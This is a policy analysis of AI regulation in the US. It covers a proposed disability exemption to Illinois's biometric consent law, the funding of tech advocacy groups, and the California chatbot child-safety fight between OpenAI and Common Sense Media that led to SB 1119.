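Describing faces to blind people can conflict with privacy law. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to get people's written consent before it collects scans of their face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Getting written consent from every stranger near a blind user in a public place is impractical, so companies may respond by switching the feature off. In 2023 Be My Eyes, an app for blind people that uses OpenAI's technology, stopped describing faces to some of its testers. One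 of them, Jonathan Mosen, objected that he should have the same information as a sighted person.

A company could use Mosen's complaint to argue for repealing the consent rule. That would solve his problem, but it would also let shops scan every customer. A narrow exemption could solve it with four conditions:

- A disabled person asks for the description, for her own use.
- The company deletes the image and any face data at once, or keeps them only on her device.
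- It does not use them for advertising, training or a database of strangers.
- The tool names only people who have agreed to it, such as her friends and colleagues.

The last condition needs no exemption, because a friend can sign a consent form. An exemption is needed only for describing strangers, for example as "a smiling man in a red coat", when a court might decide that the software scanned their faces to do it.

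Legislators have written rules like this before. Since 1996, US copyright law has let certain nonprofit organisations and government agencies make braille, audio and other accessible copies of books without the publisher's permission. Publishers keep their rights against everybody else. Similarly, under Colorado's 2024 AI act as passed (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), a company would not be guilty of discrimination for testing its own system to find discrimination.

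The exemption should cover only consent to collect data, and the company's other duties should still apply. In the American Foundation for the Blind's *The AI Quagmire*, some survey respondents said that AI descriptions had given them wrong information, such as a misread medicine label. Disabled users of visual descriptions rated them as more accurate than other users did, perhaps because many disabled users can't easily check them.

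Respondents' views on privacy suggest that the conditions would reduce support only a little. They were much more comfortable letting AI read private material if it did not save it or send it to a technology company. When a task involved private information, such as an account number, 73 per cent preferred a human to a chatbot.

### Where disability groups want stronger or lighter rules

Most people in the survey said AI made their lives easier, and two thirds of those with jobs used it at work. Disabled respondents used voice assistants for a wider range of tasks than others did. They also faced more barriers when they tried to learn, such as training they could not complete without a mouse.

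In response, the American Foundation for the Blind's policy staff asked governments to require fairness in high-impact uses, data privacy and security, and accessibility, and asked developers to build more for disabled people's needs. They did not ask for lighter privacy law, although their members would gain most from image description. These were the staff's recommendations, since the survey had no questions about preemption. But nineteen disability organisations helped shape the survey's questions, so it is a better guide to their shared concerns than a company's poll.

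Across the AI disputes, disability groups have asked for stronger rules wherever others use AI to judge disabled people in hiring, housing, insurance and public benefits. They have asked for lighter rules where disabled people choose a tool and take most of the risk themselves, as with ramp conversions. The ban on requiring robotaxi passengers to hold a driving licence also belongs in this second group, although other road users share the risk. Image description does too, but strangers bear some of the privacy risk, so an exemption needs conditions.

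Companies sometimes treat disabled people's enthusiasm for accessibility tools as support for looser laws in general. But the same person can want both an app that reads her post and a rule against software that rejects her job application. AAPD took this view in its response to the executive order, saying that AI had "immense potential" for independent living but also discriminated against disabled job candidates.

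### Who pays for the advocates

Several groups that make consumer and public interest arguments in these debates get their money from technology companies. Chamber of Progress, which the former Google policy executive Adam Kovacevich founded in 2021, presents itself as a centre-left group that wants technology to benefit everyone. It names its corporate partners on its website and says that they have no vote or veto over its positions. It opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, which the governor vetoed. Chamber of Progress is an industry group even when it argues on behalf of consumers, though it is not a front group, because it discloses its funding.

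The American Edge Project, which started in 2020 with money from Facebook (now Meta), campaigns through small business owners, local groups and former officials. It argues that heavy regulation would weaken American companies and help China. It does not have to disclose its donors, so someone who reads a local shopkeeper's article against regulation in a newspaper may not know that Meta helped pay for the campaign behind it.

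The January letter for preemption raises the same difficulty. One of its 43 signatories was Build American AI, the advocacy arm of the political committee Leading the Future. The committee had raised more than $100 million, and its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*. Build American AI's director, Nathan Leamer, supported preemption even without new federal consumer protections for AI. The letter included his name and title but no information about the funding.

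Groups on the other side often depend on foundations and rich donors. The Future of Life Institute, which signed the letter to Trahan, got most of its wealth from a cryptocurrency gift from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum. The Tech Oversight Project, which organised that letter, started with support from the philanthropy of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar.

Such donors usually don't gain money when a law passes, an important difference from companies that would save the cost of complying if it failed. But a foundation that funds only groups that already agree with it can mislead lawmakers just as a company can. Unions that signed the letters also have their members' jobs to protect.

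AAPD's record on AI is further evidence that a group's position doesn't have to follow its corporate funding. Insurance Journal reported that OpenAI and Alphabet were among the companies that pressed for national standards. AAPD opposed the moratorium, the executive order and the House negotiations, although Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo is one of its sponsors.

Members of Congress could not have worked out any of this from the letters. The signatories on both sides gave the names of their organisations and, in the January letter, their job titles, but none disclosed their funders.

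## What happened when OpenAI funded a child safety coalition in California?

In January 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families and lobbies on children's use of technology, jointly backed a California ballot measure on chatbots. A few months earlier they had been on opposite sides of a chatbot bill. The measure would have given chatbot companies new duties, though Common Sense had proposed stricter ones the previous autumn. OpenAI also funded a coalition to promote the cause, and some of the child safety groups it approached said they had not known OpenAI was paying for it.

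### The bill that Newsom vetoed

AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviours. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), these included encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, offering therapy without a licensed professional's supervision, holding erotic conversations, and putting validation of the child's beliefs ahead of facts or safety. The attorney general could have enforced the bill, and a child who suffered actual harm could have sued.

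Common Sense sponsored the bill, and 22 other groups supported it, including California's paediatricians and child psychiatrists. The six opponents on the official list were all business groups. OpenAI was not on the list, but its lobbyists also opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

The opponents made an access argument on teenagers' behalf, although the list of opponents included no youth or school group. A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that companies could comply only by banning everyone under 18 from general chatbots, which would put California's students at a disadvantage. It gave the example of a teenager who asks for weight-loss tips. The same answer could help most teenagers but encourage an eating disorder in someone who has one, and the company would not know which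 teenager was asking.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025 for much the same reason. In his veto message, reprinted in California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), he called the interactions the bill targeted "abhorrent" but feared that the bill might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots. He argued that young people have to learn to use AI safely, and promised to work on another bill the next year. He had just signed a milder law, SB 243 by Senator Steve Padilla. It requires companies to tell minors that they are talking to AI, remind them to take breaks, and have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

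The objection to the phrase "foreseeably capable" was fair, because nobody can promise that a chatbot will never flatter a teenager. But the bill defined a companion chatbot narrowly, as one that remembered the user between sessions, asked unprompted questions about feelings and kept up a dialogue on personal matters. On the face of that definition, a company could have offered teenagers a version that lacked one of these features and could still explain algebra. Such a version would have had drawbacks. OpenAI argues that memory, for example, lets teenagers continue long projects and helps ChatGPT recognise worrying patterns. But teenagers would have lost much less than under a total ban, and Newsom did not consider this option in his message.

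### Two rival ballot measures

James Steyer, the head of Common Sense, filed a ballot measure on 22 October, according to Ballotpedia's *California Prohibit Certain Uses of Artificial Intelligence by Minors and Smartphone Use*. The measure kept a ban on dangerous companion chatbots and went well beyond AB 1064. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-025* (2025), it would have sorted children's AI products by risk, required independent audits and created a public database of audit summaries. It would also have removed the exemptions for video game chatbots and voice assistants, and banned phones during lessons.

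On 5 December the lawyer Thomas Hiltachk filed a competing measure. OpenAI confirmed its involvement to the Sacramento Bee, in a story that ArcaMax carried. The *AI Companion Chatbot Safety Act* (Hiltachk, 2025) would have enacted by ballot rules that the Legislature had already passed in SB 243, with the same notices, suicide protocol and right to sue. Its main additions were a requirement for a two-thirds vote in each house to change the law and a clause, which mentioned Common Sense's measure by name, to cancel any rival measure that got fewer votes.

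Common Sense's measure contained a similar cancelling clause, so the two could not both take effect. If 55 per cent of voters had approved Common Sense's measure and 58 per cent had approved OpenAI's, California would have kept its existing, milder rules even though a majority had voted for stricter ones.

Money made that outcome more likely. Common Sense's campaign had announced an initial $1 million, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. The app companies' campaign for Proposition 22 had given Common Sense reason to fear an opponent that could far outspend it. Polls showed support for regulating chatbots, but voters might easily have confused two child safety measures on the same ballot.

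### What the merged measure kept and dropped

The two sides announced a single measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, on 9 January 2026. Common Sense said it had written the text, but Hiltachk filed it as an amendment to OpenAI's measure and remained its official proponent. The table compares the four texts.

| | AB 1064 | Common Sense's first measure | OpenAI's first measure | Merged measure |
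|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Companion chatbots, including general ones that simulate a relationship | AI products for children, and companion chatbots | Companion chatbots, as in SB 243 | Most consumer chatbots |
| Main rule | No chatbot for minors if it could foreseeably do listed harms | Ban on products of "unacceptable risk", and oversight of the rest | Notices and a suicide protocol | Age estimates, risk assessments, safeguards and parental controls |
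| Audits | None | Independent, with public summaries | None; a yearly report to the state | Independent and yearly, with full reports confidential |
| Families' right to sue | For actual harm | $5,000 per violation, up to $1 million per child, or three times the damages if greater | $1,000 per violation or actual damages if greater | As in SB 243 for the old duties; none for the new ones |
| Later changes | Simple majority | Simple majority | Two thirds, and only to further the measure's purposes | Two thirds, and only to further the measure's purposes |

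OpenAI accepted much more than it had first proposed. Companies would have had to estimate users' ages, stop targeting advertisements at children, let parents set time limits and pay for an audit every year. Some of this would have cost OpenAI little, because by August 2026 it was already using age prediction and parental controls. A smaller competitor would have had to build them, so the duties might have helped OpenAI, much as Weyerhaeuser profited from the logging limits in Yandle's account.

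Common Sense gave up the outright ban and families' new right to sue, and accepted much lower penalties. Its first measure would have let the state seek $25,000 per violation. The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), the official text from the law firm Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk, would have limited penalties to $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for wilful misconduct or false information.

### How a law that adds duties can still be permissive

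OpenAI's first measure would not have loosened any existing rules, but it was more permissive than the measure it was meant to defeat. California legislators did something similar in 2018, when they headed off a stricter ballot measure by passing the state's privacy act.

The merged measure is harder to classify because people compared it with different things. It was stricter than SB 243, the law in force, but looser than Common Sense's own first measure, which the state had cleared for signature gathering two weeks before the merger. Common Sense could argue that its first measure might have lost to OpenAI's, which would have left families with only SB 243.

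The measure's lasting effect on later laws also mattered. California legislators normally cannot change a voter-approved law without going back to the voters, unless the law allows it, so letting them amend it by a two-thirds vote is more flexible than having no amendment clause. That threshold was also easier to reach on this subject than it sounds, since two thirds of the 80-member Assembly is 54 votes and AB 1064 got 59 when it first passed there.

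The requirement that changes be "consistent with and further the purposes" of the measure was probably the stronger restriction. Those purposes included encouraging innovation as well as protecting children. If legislators had later voted to let families sue over the new duties, a company could have argued in court that voters had deliberately left enforcement to the attorney general.

### The critics and the reply

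Eight advocates wrote to legislative leaders on 4 February, objecting that the measure would limit lawsuits, keep audits secret and make the law hard to improve (Bennett, Haworth and colleagues, 2026). Three of the eight came from organisations that had supported AB 1064 alongside Common Sense.

Their strongest point concerned the measure's definition of "severe harm", which covered only significant physical injury from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. Companies would have had to assess the risk of that harm each year. A child who became deeply depressed after months of using a chatbot, but did not hurt herself, would not have met the definition. The measure addressed emotional harm elsewhere by requiring reasonable steps against content that encourages eating disorders and statements that foster emotional dependence, but a family could not have sued over a failure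 to take those steps.

The critics overstated a few points. They wrote that a company would have had to alert parents only if it was certain that a child "will" suffer harm, but the text required an alert for "a material risk". They also wrote that the public could not see the audit reports. The public could not have seen the full reports, but the attorney general would have had to publish a short summary of each one within 90 days.

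The critics were right to worry about losing class actions but may have read too much into the text. One clause preserved a child's right to sue under other laws "not as a class representative or member of a class". It did not expressly forbid class actions, though a company could have argued that it implied a ban. A ban would matter because few families would hire a lawyer over a $1,000 claim, but thousands of such claims together could be worth bringing.

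John Bennett, who directs the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, also objected that Common Sense had negotiated the deal with OpenAI on its own after child and consumer groups had lobbied together for AB 1064. The tactics also puzzled him, because advocates usually begin with a very strong proposal and bargain down in the Legislature.

In its statement to KQED, Common Sense did not answer the specific criticisms, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. It repeated that the measure would be the strongest youth AI safety law in the country, whether voters or legislators passed it. Steyer had made a fuller case in January, saying that working together was better than confusing voters with competing measures and that children needed protection now (Common Sense Media, 2026). Few laws on chatbots existed, so he may well have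 been right that no state had anything stronger, but that comparison leaves out his own first measure.

CalMatters reported that Padilla, who wrote SB 243, called the merger a significant breakthrough but preferred to leave the matter to the Legislature, where the public could comment.

In March, EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined other groups in asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure. They wrote that at least seven families had sued the company over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations, and that more than a million users a week talked to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts. With that many users, a lot depends on the rules, although the figure does not show that ChatGPT harmed them, since many people with such thoughts look for someone to talk to. The groups mainly argued that a company with OpenAI's record should not write the rules.

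### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

The state cleared the measure for signature gathering on 10 February. Its supporters needed 546,651 signatures by 10 August, according to the California Secretary of State's *Child Safety Requirements For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Products, Including Chatbots* (2026). Common Sense met the opposing groups in February. The campaign then put the measure on hold and began negotiating with legislators, according to Wikiwand's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*, an encyclopedia article based on reporting by the San Francisco Standard.

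OpenAI supported the new effort through the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which appeared in public on 17 March. The Standard found that OpenAI was the coalition's only funder and put its pledge at $10 million, a figure repeated in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding*. Three OpenAI lawyers had formed the coalition's campaign committee on 8 January, the day Hiltachk filed the merged text, according to a summary of the Standard's findings on the blog of Mysterium VPN, a software company.

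In February, organisers sent child safety groups emails that described the measure as "sponsored by Common Sense". In March they emailed again, asking groups to endorse a list of policy priorities, which the Standard called "vague but fairly uncontroversial". Neither the coalition's home page nor its list of members mentioned OpenAI. Some groups said they had not realised how deeply the company was involved, and at least two withdrew when they found out. The leader of one nonprofit said the discovery gave "a very grimy feeling", according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*.

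Futurism's *Open Secrets* calls the coalition a front group, and the label fits better here than for any other alliance described so far. OpenAI created and funded the coalition, but people who received its emails could not tell this from its website. OpenAI had publicly supported the measure since January, so its interest in the subject was not hidden, but it did not disclose that it was behind the request. Local news coverage of the launch also made the group seem independent. NBC Bay Area reported that OpenAI was "joining forces with a group", according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*, although the company's own lawyers had set that group up.

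The groups that withdrew seem to have left because their names would lend credibility to a company whose involvement in the coalition they had not known about. Their views on child safety had probably not changed, and the priorities they had endorsed were mild. They could have looked for the funder in campaign filings, but a small charity is unlikely to check those before answering a friendly email.

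OpenAI could have avoided most of the damage by disclosing its funding in one sentence of the emails. Some groups would have refused to join, but those that joined would have been better evidence of support.

### The law that replaced the measure

The Legislature responded with SB 1119, by Padilla, with Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. In April it had a companion bill in the Assembly, and both included audits and a right for families to sue, according to Wicks (2026). The California Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups opposed SB 1119 unless amended, but called it an important step in the right direction. They also said such questions belonged in the Legislature, not on the ballot, which was Padilla's view too.

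The final bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4. According to Senator Steve Padilla, families can sue over violations of the rules on crisis referrals, notices to parents, default protections and harmful outputs. They apparently cannot sue over a missed audit or a poor risk assessment. This right to sue is narrower than the general one in AB 1064 but broader than the merged measure, which would have given families no right to sue over any of its new duties.

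OpenAI endorsed the bill on 28 August, less than three weeks after the ballot measure's signature deadline. OpenAI (2026) told Newsom that the bill built on the company's work on that measure, and argued that it preserved teenagers' access to useful features such as memory. It added that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT turn to it in a given week for learning, information, skills or productivity. This is OpenAI's own figure, and it does not show how many of these teenagers also use ChatGPT for companionship. Common Sense put the share of teenagers who use AI companions for social purposes or relationships at about a third. Both figures can be true, which is why legislators tried to restrict some conversations without cutting off teenagers' access.

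Newsom signed the bill on 10 September. It is named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents are suing OpenAI. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law sets time limits for minors and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

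The same day, Newsom signed a social media law that resembles the bill he had vetoed. It requires companies to either remove "addictive" features such as infinite scroll for users under 16 or bar those users altogether. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had asked him to veto it, arguing that it would amount to a ban and cut young people off from essential information. Newsom had accepted that argument for chatbots in 2025 but did not accept it for social media in 2026.

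SB 1119 is the best available evidence of what the merged ballot measure might have displaced. The law gave families more power to sue than the measure would have, and legislators can amend it by a simple majority, so the measure was more permissive by that comparison. But the comparison is imperfect because the measure may have helped to produce the law. Legislators knew that OpenAI had a text ready and could pay for a campaign, and OpenAI would have found it hard to oppose audits and age estimates that it had already accepted in public. Even Bennett and his fellow critics had hoped that the measure would inform a more thorough bill.

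The critics did not win on every point. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), audit reports under the new law stay confidential, as they would have under the ballot measure, and the attorney general will publish a yearly report on them starting in 2028. In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, O'Leary (2026) wrote that further study during implementation could "help improve key provisions", but did not say which provisions OpenAI would like to change.
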